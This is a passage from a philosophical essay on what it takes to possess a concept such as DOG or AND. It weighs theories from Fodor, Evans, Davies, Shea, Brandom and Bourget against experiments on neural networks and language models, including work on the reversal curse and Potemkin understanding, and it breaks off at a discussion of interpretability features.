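Båve has heard the same complaint about his own definition, and he concedes that anyone who satisfies it must have the concept. He denies that this makes the definition circular, because neither AND nor any synonym appears in its conditions. Likewise, we can identify a ship's captain as the person whose orders the crew follow, although only the captain fits that description.

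That is a good answer to a charge of circular definition, but Fodor also claims that understanding must come before inference and can't consist in it, because nobody can draw an inference without understanding its premises. Erenfryd (2021) replies that a learner can conform to a rule without representing it. He imagines someone with no concepts who produces sounds that happen to match sentences of a language. Other people correct this learner, whose transitions between sounds come to agree with theirs. The learner never has to consult a rule that contains the concept, and understands the sentences only when enough of the right transitions are in place. On this account, neither understanding nor inference comes first.

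This seems to me the right direction for a reply, but it raises a problem. To avoid the circle, Erenfryd must describe the learner's early transitions without assuming that the learner understands anything. If agreement with other speakers were then enough for having AND, a patient with conjunctivitis could have it too. If more were necessary, Erenfryd would have to specify it without mentioning an understanding of "and". Theorists who appeal only to associative strength avoid Fodor's circle completely, since one state can cause another whether or not anyone understands either. For the same reason, they have the most trouble explaining why the patient lacks AND.

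### Thinking and doing

In *Putting Concepts to Work*, Prinz and Clark ask what concepts are for in order to defend the approach that Fodor attacks. They object that his theory allows for a creature that only thinks and never acts, and for one whose actions have nothing to do with its concepts. Evolved creatures are not like that, because brains exist to guide bodies through a complicated world. A gazelle that has to work out whether a lion is dangerous will probably not live long, so evolution would favor making some transitions fast.

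Fodor could accept this about every animal and still deny that having a concept consists in being able to act on it. Prinz and Clark might answer that we often define something by its function, as we do with a heart. But a heart that has stopped is still a heart, so a concept could have the function of guiding action even in a thinker who can no longer make any of the easy transitions that once made it useful.

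## What more might possession require?

A home alarm with a camera could have four internal states: "dog at the door", "cat in the garden", "animal at the door" and "animal in the garden". It moves instantly and reliably from "dog at the door" to "animal at the door", and from "cat in the garden" to "animal in the garden". But it has no state for a cat at the door or a dog in the garden. Our label for one of its states contains the word "dog", but no part of the state itself stands for dogs. The alarm seems to lack the concept DOG even though it makes these transitions easily, so philosophers have looked for what else a thinker needs.

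### Recombining concepts

Gareth Evans set out the best-known condition in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under his generality constraint, someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G they can think of, and that b is F, for every thing b they can think of. Anyone who can think that Fido is hungry and that Rex is asleep must therefore be able to think that Fido is asleep and that Rex is hungry.

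Evans's reason is that the thought that Fido is hungry draws on two abilities, one for thinking about Fido and one for thinking about hunger. If someone could think that Fido is hungry, but could think nothing else about Fido and could not think of anything else as hungry, we would have no grounds for attributing two abilities, or two concepts, to them. Someone who needs a minute to put each thought together can still meet the constraint, because it does not require that the thoughts come easily.

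Taken literally, Evans's Generality Constraint is very demanding. Anyone with the concepts JULIUS CAESAR and PRIME NUMBER would have to be able to think that Julius Caesar is a prime number. Evans made an exception for such mismatched combinations, and he regarded the constraint as an ideal that people only approximate. Animals are a harder case. When baboons hear a recording in which a low-ranking female seems to threaten a high-ranking one, they look towards the loudspeaker for longer than usual, which suggests that they can represent the relative rank of many pairs in the troop. But they may be unable to think about rank among leopards. If so, the constraint suggests that they have no concept of rank, though one could also say that they have a concept with a narrow range of use.

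Elisabeth Camp (2009) requires a thinker to be able to form many of the possible combinations, though not all, but adds that they must be able to do so without having the situation in front of them. Suppose an engineer rebuilds the alarm with separate components for animals and places, so that it can register any animal in any place. It still represents a dog in the garden only when the camera shows one, so it can't consider what would happen if a dog got in.

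Camp adds this requirement because thoughts about absent things make planning possible. A chimpanzee that strips the leaves from a twig before it sets off for a termite mound seems to be using thoughts about termites it can't yet see. Camp offers this account as a middle position between cognitive scientists who think recombination is enough for having concepts and philosophers who think concepts require language.

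Camp's addition may be a condition on using concepts rather than on having them. A creature that could think "the dog is in the garden" only on seeing a dog there might have the concept DOG but be unable to plan with it. Language models are also hard to classify, because they answer questions about dogs with no dog present but produce text only in response to other text. Everything they do could therefore count as independent of the stimulus or as dependent on it. Given Camp's concern with planning, a better question is whether a model can work out what to do about a situation that nobody has described to it.

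### One cause behind many transitions

Evans and Camp are concerned with what a thinker can do. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a thinker's inner workings matter too, because being a neural network does not ensure that a system able to represent John's loving Mary can also represent Mary's loving John. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) distinguishes four meanings of "the systematicity of thought". It argues that the conflict Fodor and Pylyshyn saw between systematicity and networks is only apparent, but that networks had yet to meet a harder form of the challenge.

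Martin Davies proposed a condition on these inner workings in 1990. He wanted to know when a system has tacit knowledge of a rule, which is more than behaving in accordance with the rule but less than storing a statement of it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains his answer with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Davies has three requirements:

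1. The system's inputs and outputs are about something. Here they are about attractions and cities.
2. Where several transitions share a pattern, a single internal mechanism is responsible for all of them. One mechanism takes every sentence about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris", and another takes every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate to "Berlin".
3. Inputs that are alike in meaning share some physical property that engages the right mechanism, such as a pattern of activity that occurs whenever a sentence is about the Eiffel Tower.

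The reason for asking about mechanisms comes from W. V. Quine's objection to Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour, and Quine asked what makes one of them the set that guides it. Davies can answer that the internal causes differ. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would output "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower just as quickly as a network with a shared mechanism. But altering one memorised link would change only one answer, whereas altering the shared mechanism would change all the answers about the Eiffel Tower.

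The same contrast applies to DOG. One system might have a thousand separate links, such as one from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido is an animal" and another from "Rex is a dog" to "Rex is an animal". A second system might have a single "dog" component that leads to "animal" whatever the name. Each transition could be equally strong in both systems, but only the second has anything we could identify as its concept DOG. Davies requires less than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, because the shared mechanism may be specific to dogs, whereas their built-in rules depend on logical form.

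Davies thought that neural networks of the usual kind fail his third requirement. He relied on Paul Smolensky's observation that a network's pattern of activity for coffee differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If no pattern is common to every input about coffee, nothing ensures that those inputs all engage the same mechanism. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, Davies argued that our everyday picture of people as thinkers who have concepts and draw inferences supports the hypothesis that people think in an inner language. Networks of the usual kind conflict with that hypothesis, so he also discussed whether we would need to give up the everyday picture if brains turned out to be such networks.

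Budding thinks Davies's requirement is too strict. A language model represents words as vectors, and words with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. She argues that this closeness can replace an identical shared property if it leads the model to process similar inputs in the same way. As evidence that it does, she cites experiments by Meng and colleagues, in which changing one stored fact in the model GPT-J also changed its answers to most paraphrases and left most unrelated answers unchanged.

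Closeness comes in degrees, however, so Budding's version also has the problem of setting a threshold for how close two vectors must be to count as alike. Words that occur in similar contexts also get similar vectors, so the vectors for "hot" and "cold" are close together, yet a thinker who treated HOT and COLD alike would soon make harmful mistakes. The editing experiments are better evidence than the vectors because they test directly for a common cause. Even so, Budding warns that a fact may be spread over several layers of a network, and that one set of units may serve several unrelated purposes.

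Davies's stricter version also has the odd result that a network that uses the same connections for every input falls in the same class as a look-up table, which stores each answer separately.

A common cause is probably not enough for having a concept. English speakers may have a single mechanism that makes verbs agree with their subjects, but many have never heard of subjects and lack the concept GRAMMATICAL SUBJECT. Budding accepts that tacit knowledge may have no conceptual content, and she sets aside whether it is really knowledge. Evans had pointed out that people use tacit knowledge only for particular tasks, such as forming sentences, while a belief can serve many purposes.

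A common cause is probably not necessary either. Suppose a woman's brain uses one mechanism for dogs she hears about and another for dogs she reads about, and both work perfectly. If she can combine what she hears with what she reads, it would be strange to say that she has no concept DOG, or that she has two. Davies could look for a common cause further on, where the two mechanisms meet, but it isn't clear why her having the concept should depend on there being one.

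### Working with special-purpose systems

Shea's book *Concepts at the Interface* is about thinking that mixes imagination with reasoning. Someone who wonders whether a wardrobe will go up a narrow staircase may imagine turning it and find that it sticks at the bend. They may then reason that it would fit without its doors, that the doors are screwed on, and that they need a screwdriver. On his account, concepts are what people recombine in deliberation, and they can also activate special-purpose systems, such as those for perceiving, moving, finding one's way and evaluating.

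Shea (2023) describes the two sides of such thinking as different kinds of computation. Content-specific computations use steps suited to one subject matter, as when visual imagination rotates a shape, while non-content-specific computations, such as modus ponens, use steps that work for any subject. Human concepts are used in both and mediate between them, so what a person learns by picturing the wardrobe can become a premise in general reasoning.

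A model trained only on text might go straight from "the wardrobe is wider than the stairs" to "it will not fit", and always be right, without being able to picture a wardrobe or stairs. Sarah Fisher raised the question of such models in a symposium on the book, pointing out that language models lack many of the systems people use to run simulations. They do not seem to have sensorimotor representations or a map of the space around them, and it is unclear whether they evaluate anything, let alone have feelings about it. Do they therefore lack concepts?

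In his reply in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea declines to require "plug-and play", his term for the ability to connect with these systems, for having concepts. He regards "concept" as a theoretical term that we can define in several ways. A demanding definition would include working memory, control of attention, monitoring of one's own thinking, and a "global playground" where representations from different systems fit together into one picture of a situation. A narrow definition might include only the capacity for general recombination. Young children, some animals and some computer systems could then have concepts, but having concepts would not give them the power of human thinking.

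Shea thinks that mixing the two kinds of computation helps people with the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant to a decision without checking everything one knows. Someone who pictures the wardrobe on the stairs takes account of its height and the bend without having to list them. If this is right, a system without special-purpose resources is missing something important, however we define "concept".

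It is also hard to say which systems lack such resources. Shea mentions Anders Søgaard's suggestion that a language model can learn from text how similar the colours are to one another. If it can, perhaps it has a special-purpose representation of colour that it could use to run simulations. Adding pictures, video or a robot's controls might provide more such resources. The global playground may still be missing, and Shea does not know whether it is nearly achievable or far beyond current methods.

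A strict plug-and-play requirement would also be hard to reconcile with human concepts. Some people report that they cannot form mental images, yet they have the concepts WARDROBE and STAIRCASE. They may use other special-purpose systems instead, but it is hard to name one that anyone needs in order to have JUSTICE or PRIME NUMBER.

Shea's refusal to choose a definition is sensible if the aim is to explain human thinking. It is a less satisfying answer to Fisher, because "on some definitions" leaves open whether a model can have thoughts about dogs. But Shea is also cautious because he began with examples, the representations that people use in deliberation, and even free recombination might turn out not to be true of them. In that case, he says, we would have been wrong about concepts, but we could correct our theory and still be talking about the same representations.

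### Commitments and reasons

A parrot could learn to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Robert Brandom uses this example to distinguish responding reliably to red things from applying the concept RED. The parrot responds to red things much as iron responds to damp air by rusting. A person who says "That's red" commits themselves to the thing being red and to what follows from that, such as its being coloured. They are no longer entitled to call it green. Other people can ask for their reasons, or object that everything looks red in this light.

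We could teach the parrot to add "That's coloured" after every "That's red", so that it moved easily between the right words. On Brandom's view, this would only give the parrot a longer response. To have the concept, it would have to treat "That's coloured" as something it must defend or withdraw along with "That's red".

Brandom appeals to norms because he thinks regular behaviour can't explain the difference between correct and incorrect responses. Any series of responses fits some regularity, just as any finite series of sums fits both addition and some version of quus. If following a rule only meant behaving regularly, we could always find a rule that the parrot had followed, and it could never make a mistake.

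Language models produce and criticise inferences far better than any parrot, and Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits these models better than its rivals do. One rival holds that a word's meaning is its distribution, the contexts in which it occurs, but they find that this explains too little about modern models. Another holds that a sentence's meaning is the conditions under which it is true. Arai and Tsugawa object that truth for a language model is relative to its training data, so its sentences would have no meaning on this theory, and they reject the theory because they find that result counterintuitive. Brandom explains meaning by the norms of a linguistic practice, which they think lets them avoid asking whether a model has intentions or is conscious.

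The objection to truth conditions assumes that models' sentences have meaning, so it will not persuade people who deny this. Because the theory is neutral about minds, it could also be right about what a model's sentences mean and still leave open whether the model has any concepts. The sentences in a printed encyclopedia, for example, stand in inferential relations and belong to a practice with norms, but the encyclopedia has no concepts.

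Arai and Tsugawa look for norms in training that uses human rankings of a model's answers. They combine this with a consensus theory of truth for language models, though they accept that Brandom's philosophy is hard to reconcile with how networks process language.

A 2026 article, "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons", draws on the same philosophical tradition but reaches the opposite verdict. The space of reasons is Wilfrid Sellars's phrase for the practice of justifying what one says and being open to challenge. According to the article, language models remain outside this practice and do not genuinely understand. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, agrees, and uses Brandom's argument about regularities to claim that models conform to patterns that look like rules but do not respond to the norms themselves. Sambrotta therefore regards their statements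 as simulations of assertions and proposes calling such communication "degenerate speech acts".

I do not think training on human rankings is enough to answer Sambrotta. The people who rank the answers apply norms, and training makes the model more likely to give the answers they prefer. A trainer who gives the parrot a nut for saying "red" at the right moment does much the same. If rewards do not give the parrot a commitment, rewards alone do not give the model one either.

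Conversation is better evidence for Arai and Tsugawa's view. If a user points out that a model has called the same wall both red and green, a current model will usually withdraw one of the statements and may explain the mistake. Users can also keep track of what the model has said and hold it to those statements, which is how Brandom thinks people treat one another. But the model is not always the one held responsible for what it says. If an airline's chatbot promises a refund, the airline owes the money. One could say that the chatbot speaks for the airline, and Sambrotta considers this "proxy" view of assertion before settling on a simulation view instead.

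The dispute therefore depends on whether a speaker can have commitments just by responding to challenges in the right way, or must also have something at stake. Sambrotta thinks no behaviour, however sophisticated, can establish the necessary status by itself, which makes it hard to say what a model could do to acquire it. This view also raises a question about children, whose parents treat "dog!" as a claim and correct it long before the child can give a reason for it. Brandom is willing to say that very young children and animals lack concepts in his sense. Many psychologists who study how infants classify objects would take this as a reason to use a different sense of "concept".

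### Thinking about dogs as such

Fodor objects to making thought depend on norms at all. He argues that if having a concept consists in getting things right, then psychological facts depend on the possibility of someone assessing them. Mountains and sinkholes do not depend on an assessor, and he sees no reason why thoughts should. In his example from Proust, Swann cannot stop thinking about Odette. Fodor takes this to be a fact about Swann's mind that is neither correct nor incorrect.

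Fodor's own view, which he calls Cartesian, is that having the concept DOG means being able to think about dogs as such. On this view, a child can sort dogs and draw conclusions about them because the child can already think about them.

The words "as such" exclude some systems that make all the expected transitions. Suppose a computer at a kennel has a state that means "one of Granny's favourite animals", and her favourites have always been dogs. Years of records link the state to BARKS, LEASH and ANIMAL as strongly as we like. The computer can represent the dogs in the kennel, but as Granny's favourites, so on Fodor's view it need not have the concept DOG.

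It is less clear that Fodor has explained what having a concept is. Thinking about dogs as such seems to be just having thoughts that contain the concept DOG, and the ability to have such thoughts is what we wanted to explain. If we ask why the kennel computer's state doesn't represent dogs as such, answering that the computer lacks DOG doesn't explain why.

Elsewhere, Fodor explains what a mental representation is about by its causal connections with things in the world, and explains how two concepts of the same things can differ by treating the concepts as different representations. That theory might explain, without mentioning any inferences, why a state is about dogs. But then the explanation comes from the theory of content, and "being able to think about dogs as such" only names the result. Fodor's formula is most useful as a denial that any list of easy transitions, however long or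 well chosen, could define what it is to have DOG.

McGinn thinks even this formula ties concepts too closely to their use. Fodor believes in innate concepts, and McGinn asks why someone could not have an innate concept without ever being able to think with it. For McGinn, a concept is a representation that can combine with others, and the ability to think about something is a typical consequence of having the concept of it.

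This view separates possession from ability, but it makes possession harder to recognise. Suppose a baby is born with a brain structure that no process ever uses. To call the structure a concept of faces, we would have to say what makes it about faces and what lets it combine with anything. Evolution might have selected it for a role in thinking about faces, but then the explanation still involves the ability to think about faces, even though this baby never has that ability.

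### Grasping a thought

Perhaps the kennel computer instead lacks any conscious understanding of what its states are about. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, distinguishes believing something from grasping it. In his example, Jane has smoked for fifteen years and knows all about the risks. When a colleague who smokes gets lung cancer, Jane grasps the danger and quits. She has learned something about her colleague, but she already believed everything that matters about smoking.

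Bourget describes a similar change in his thinking about the Sun. He found it easy to learn that the Sun's volume is about 1,300,000 times the Earth's, but hard to grasp this until he compared the two to a basketball and an apple seed.

Bourget compares two explanations of grasping. According to the inferential theory, grasping a thought is a matter of its inferential role in a broad sense, including its influence on decisions. Jane's belief had little effect on her actions before her colleague fell ill, and a large effect afterwards. According to the phenomenal theory, grasping depends on conscious experience. Picturing the basketball beside the apple seed makes a person conscious of the proportion in a way that the number does not, and this may lead to better reasoning. Bourget argues that the phenomenal theory is more plausible.

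Arithmetic gives an example of easy transitions without grasping. In binary, 15 × 16 = 240 becomes 1111 × 10000 = 11110000. Anyone who has learned to copy the zeros can give the answer at once, perhaps without any idea of how large the number is. 7 × 100 = 700 is obvious in decimal, but most people have to work out the same multiplication in binary, 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100. Bourget argues that if we grasped the numbers themselves, the notation would make no difference. He thinks that with large numbers we mostly grasp symbols and rules, which let us imitate someone who grasps the numbers.

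A fluent language model might be in the same position on every subject. A defender of the inferential theory could reply that the person who copies the zeros has only a narrow skill. Someone who grasped how large 240 is could also judge whether 240 chairs would fit in a hall. But this reply works less well for the volume of the Sun, which is about 1.4 billion billion cubic kilometres. Bourget can use this number in all sorts of calculations, yet he says nothing in his mind would have been different if the numeral had stood for a number ten times larger.

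Bourget's examples suggest that having a concept does not require grasping. The people in them already have the beliefs they fail to grasp, and nobody can believe something without having the concepts involved. Jane had the concept CANCER before her colleague's diagnosis. Most of us can reason about a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, although we can't visualise one. If possession required a full grasp, hardly anyone would have the concept TESSERACT, and perhaps nobody would have the concept of a million.

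Colour is the best case for a connection between consciousness and concepts. Knut Nordby, a vision scientist who saw no colours, had a thorough knowledge of the physics of colour and the physiology of colour vision, but wrote that this knowledge could not help him understand what colours are really like. Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. She already believes that ripe tomatoes are red, but she seems to grasp what that means only when she first sees something red.

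Many philosophers explain Mary's progress by saying she acquires a new concept of red, one that depends on having had the experience. That would make consciousness necessary for this concept. But before she left the room, Mary could wonder whether tomatoes are red, be wrong about it and change her mind, so she must have had another concept of red that did not depend on seeing it.

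## What do tests of neural networks show?

Nobody knows how to test whether a neural network grasps what red is like. Some other proposed conditions for possessing a concept are easier to test, because researchers can record and change any number inside a network. They can check whether a network recombines what it has learned, and whether a single internal state is responsible for many of its transitions.

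### Fodor's conditions as pass-or-fail tests

In 1998 Fodor listed the conditions he thought concepts must meet: they are causes and effects in the mind, they apply to things in the world, they are parts of thoughts and of one another, people learn many of them, and different people can share them. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned most of this list into "unit tests", a programmer's term for small checks that software either passes or fails. They ran the tests on five image-classifying networks, three that had already learned from large collections of pictures and two that started from random weights.

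The images showed simple shapes in 18 classes with made-up names. A "dax", for example, is a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines. Other classes have different layouts, shapes or outlines, so DAX is a complex concept with HORIZONTAL, OVAL and CLEAN as its parts. Lovering and Pavlick tested four things:

1. Whether the labels depend on the right features. On images that differed only in their defining features, the networks were about 98 per cent correct. When 99 per cent of the daxes in training were red, and every other class had its own colour too, the three experienced networks still got about 75 per cent right on images where colour was no guide. Guessing would give 5.6 per cent.
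2. Whether a part such as HORIZONTAL stays the same in different contexts. Lovering and Pavlick trained a probe, a simple program that reads a network's internal activity, to tell the layouts apart using only three classes. Such probes were still right about 75 per cent of the time on classes with other shapes and outlines.
3. Whether one can remove a part and leave the others. After Lovering and Pavlick erased the information about layout, probes could barely detect layout but could usually still detect shape and outline.
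4. Whether the parts cause the label. With layout erased, a network should no longer be able to tell a dax from a vertical arrangement of the same ovals. All five networks still could.

A network can therefore contain information about layout that a researcher can read and remove, while its labels depend on something else. It may have a state for DAX as a whole that is independent of its state for HORIZONTAL, much as the home alarm had a state for a dog at the door but none for dogs in general. But the erasing tool may also explain the result, because it removes one simple pattern at a time. When Lovering and Pavlick used it repeatedly, it damaged the information about every feature. They could not tell which explanation was right.

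When 150 people did the same task, their majority answer was right only 63 per cent of the time. They often confused clean outlines with fuzzy ones. Nobody would conclude from this that they lacked the concept FUZZY, so a network's better score does not prove that the network has it.

Experiments on language models have shown causes more clearly. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe one in which researchers erased a model's information about whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. The model then got worse at matching verbs to subjects, so it had been using that information. This is the kind of common cause Davies asked for, though such a cause is probably not enough for having a concept.

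Combining HORIZONTAL with OVAL is also simpler than forming a thought in which order matters, such as that John loves Mary. Researchers test this in language models with small artificial languages, so that they know exactly which combinations appeared in training. According to Millière and Buckner, standard models are almost perfect at putting known words into familiar sentence patterns. In earlier tests, the models failed almost completely at new patterns, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in training. Later work traced much of this failure to quirks in how the tests encoded the answers, and the models improved significantly once researchers removed those quirks. Evans's constraint seems to require only new combinations in familiar patterns, since "Mary loves John" has the same pattern as "John loves Mary". On that reading, the models come close to meeting the constraint, at least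 in artificial languages.

### Similarity ratings and free association

The small network that linked DOG more strongly with LEASH than with ANIMAL had learned only which things occur together. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* that predicting text can produce something better organised. They gave language models a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded the internal state from which the model produced the word "moon". The models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as chatbots. The main one, LLaMA3-70B, gave the exact word for 80 per cent of the descriptions after seeing one worked example, and for 89 per cent after seeing 24.

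Xu and colleagues then measured how close these states were to one another. Closeness correlated with people's ratings of how similar two things are at 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. An older method, which gives each word a fixed vector based on the contexts it occurs in, reached only 0.46. They conclude that the older method mostly captures association, whereas the models' states capture similarity. Comparing states also let them sort objects into categories such as animals and food with 91 per cent accuracy, and predict how people would rate animals for speed or size. The states matched human judgments least well where colour and texture mattered.

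These results support Piantadosi and Hill's idea that predicting text can give a model roughly the right conceptual roles. But they describe how a model's states are arranged, and Xu and colleagues accept that models may not use these states when they generate ordinary text.

In May 2026, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou reported in *The Grounding Gap* that models' writing can be much less humanlike. They repeated an experiment in which people had listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "sympathy", the instructions gave the sample answers "hug, friends, joy, sun". The researchers gave the same instructions to 21 language models, ten times each. They sorted the answers into four types and compared how often each type came up for each noun. Two of the types appear in the table below, and the other two were answers about the senses and answers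 about social situations.

| | Feelings and inner states | Verbal associations | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The best of the 21 models, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.38. A second experiment used 235 abstract words and a different way of sorting the answers. In that experiment, the best model reached 0.37 and people reached 0.92.

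These correlations do not measure whether someone or something possesses a concept. The figure for people compares the averages of two groups, and any one person would match a group less closely. A lawyer who hears "justice" may think first of statutes and still have the concept JUSTICE. The small model Qwen3 8B also scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.37 against 0.26, but it is unlikely to have a better command of abstract concepts.

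The two studies reach such different results partly because they tested different things. Xu and colleagues looked at internal states, mostly for concrete objects, in models without chatbot training. Chlapanis and colleagues looked at written answers about abstract words from models with that training. They also tested two of these differences, and each explained part of the gap but not most of it. For concrete words, the models' correlations rose to between 0.36 and 0.53, still far below the 0.92 for people. A version of Qwen3 8B without chatbot training scored 0.45, against 0.36 for the chatbot version with the same prompt.

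The wording of the question mattered more. Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same 21 models to rate how strongly they related various nouns to emotion, colour, morality and other dimensions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, out of an expected maximum of about 0.87. On the 93 words used in both tasks, the models achieved 78 per cent of the possible agreement when rating and 32 per cent when listing. They evidently have information about which words go with feelings, even though they don't list feelings first.

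The listing task tests ease in something like Hume's sense, since the instructions asked for whatever came to mind "as spontaneously as possible". The rating task is closer to Båve's definition, which concerns what a thinker would conclude when considering a particular question. So the same model, having learned the same things, can seem unlike people on one reading of ease and quite like them on another.

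### From A to B but not back

Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can say who the first woman in space was. In 2023, Berglund, Tong and colleagues showed in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't make this inference. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When the description came before the name in training, as it does here, the model answered questions with the right name 96.7 per cent of the time. When the name came first, it almost never did, and the right name was no more probable than a random one from the same training set.

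GPT-4 showed a similar pattern on questions about real people. Berglund and colleagues found that it could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but, given the parent's name, could identify the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

A model is sometimes right to make a transition in only one direction. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, dogs are animals, but a model that went from "this is an animal" to "this is a dog" would usually be wrong.

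Even the real failures are poor evidence that a model lacks a concept. GPT-4 can easily conclude that B is A if "A is B" is in the prompt, so it can form both thoughts and infer one from the other. But it can't retrieve a fact it learned in training as "A is B" when the question is about B. People have similar trouble. Someone who has learned Italian only by reading may know that "cane" means dog but be unable to recall "cane" when they want to mention a dog, even though they have the concept DOG. They would probably recognise "cane" on a list, however, whereas GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than other names.

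Wang and Sun asked in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) whether networks of this type can learn reversal at all. They gave each person or thing in the training data its own internal code from the start, so the network never had to work out from a name who or what a sentence was about. Standard networks then learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the correct answer always ranks first.

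The trouble with reversing facts seems to come from names. Wang and Sun suggest that a network represents Tom Smith in one way when it reads about him and in another when it is about to produce his name, and fails to connect the two. They also think similar names interfere with each other, because anything the network learns about Tom Smith changes connections it uses for other Toms and Smiths. A network they designed to predict internal codes instead of words reversed facts much better, but it got worse as more people shared a first or last name.

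Davies's condition requires a single component that recurs in all of a network's states about Tom Smith. If Wang and Sun are right, a network may have no such component. But that doesn't necessarily mean it lacks a concept of him, because it might have two, like a reader who doesn't know that George Orwell and Eric Blair are the same person.

Other researchers have reduced the failure by changing how they train the models. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid words in the training sentences and had two fairly small models fill them in, so that the models sometimes had to produce the beginning of a fact from its end. Models with ordinary training reversed almost none of the facts about fictional celebrities. After the new training, BERT-Large reversed 86 per cent and Gemma-3 4B 45 per cent. When the training never required the models to produce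 the name at the start of a fact, they reversed none.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for a connection inside the models between a fact and its reverse. The models' internal states for the two were far apart. In Gemma, a probe could not distinguish the step between these states from the step between two unrelated facts. In BERT, it could not distinguish that step from the step between two facts about the same subject. They conclude that the models probably store each direction as a separate entry, though their probe could have missed a more complicated connection.

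A model with two entries for a fact might answer in both directions as quickly and dependably as a model with one, so measuring how easy the transitions are would not tell us which type we had. It is less clear whether the difference matters to possessing a concept, because Coda-Forno and colleagues studied how models store facts. People may also store some facts twice, as children do when they learn "seven eights are fifty-six" and "eight sevens are fifty-six" as separate lines of a times table.

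### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A student who can define a haiku can usually also recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether the same is true of language models. The title refers to the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors. They asked seven models about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Even when a model's definition was right, it misjudged just over a quarter of the examples that Mancoridis and colleagues showed it. It also went wrong 40 per cent of the time when it had to write an example or edit one. (The published error rate for judging examples is 0.55, because Mancoridis and colleagues double it so that guessing scores 1.)

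In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no human would give this combination of answers. They say exams can test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways, so a student who correctly answers well-chosen questions must understand the concept. If models can misunderstand in other ways, passing the same exam is much weaker evidence that they understand it.

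Their argument relies on an informal comparison with people. They give examples of mistakes that they say nobody who understood the concept would make, but they did not give people the same tasks. Many students can define iambic pentameter and still write a line that doesn't scan. Models may also have special trouble with rhyme, because they process text as words and pieces of words, without its sound. Millière and Buckner warn that a model may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure, just as it may succeed by using a shortcut.

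Another experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues helps to distinguish failing to understand a concept from using it unreliably. They asked each model to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model whether what it had produced was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 2 per cent, yet DeepSeek-R1 misjudged nearly as many of the researchers' examples as GPT-4o did.

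GPT-4o's contradictions look like unreliable use of a concept. DeepSeek-R1 might instead have been consistently applying a slightly different concept, like the toddler whose word "dog" covers every four-legged animal, or it might have chosen easy examples for itself. Neither pattern shows that a model had no concept, and on any theory that allows for errors, a model can have the concept SLANT RHYME and occasionally misapply it.

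All seven models are now out of date, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. But a gap between stating and using can still appear. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, from October 2026, compares how well models recognise what a character in a story knows with how well they use this to predict or judge what the character does. For instance, a model might recognise that a shopper can't know the food in a sealed packet is mouldy, and still predict that the shopper will complain before buying it. On one set of stories, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4 per cent of the time but correctly answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions about the character's actions.

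The gap depended heavily on the task. It ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points on those stories but never exceeded 8.5 points on another set. On a third set, a Qwen model did better at the questions that required it to use what it knew. Interventions such as asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap. Where that works, the model could presumably use the concept all along but needed prompting, like the woman with a brain injury who had to remind herself about "and".

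According to *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a 2026 talk, current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If so, we should interpret their failures as carefully as their successes. If a child defined a rhyme scheme and then broke it, we would have some reason to suspect that the child had memorized the definition. We don't yet know how often memorization explains this kind of failure in a model.

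### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Looking inside a model might avoid these difficulties with its answers. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues used a method that breaks a network's activity down into "features", patterns that can be present more or less strongly. They found millions of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic, and one seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use this feature to argue that a language model can have something that works like a human concept. Their argument has several steps:

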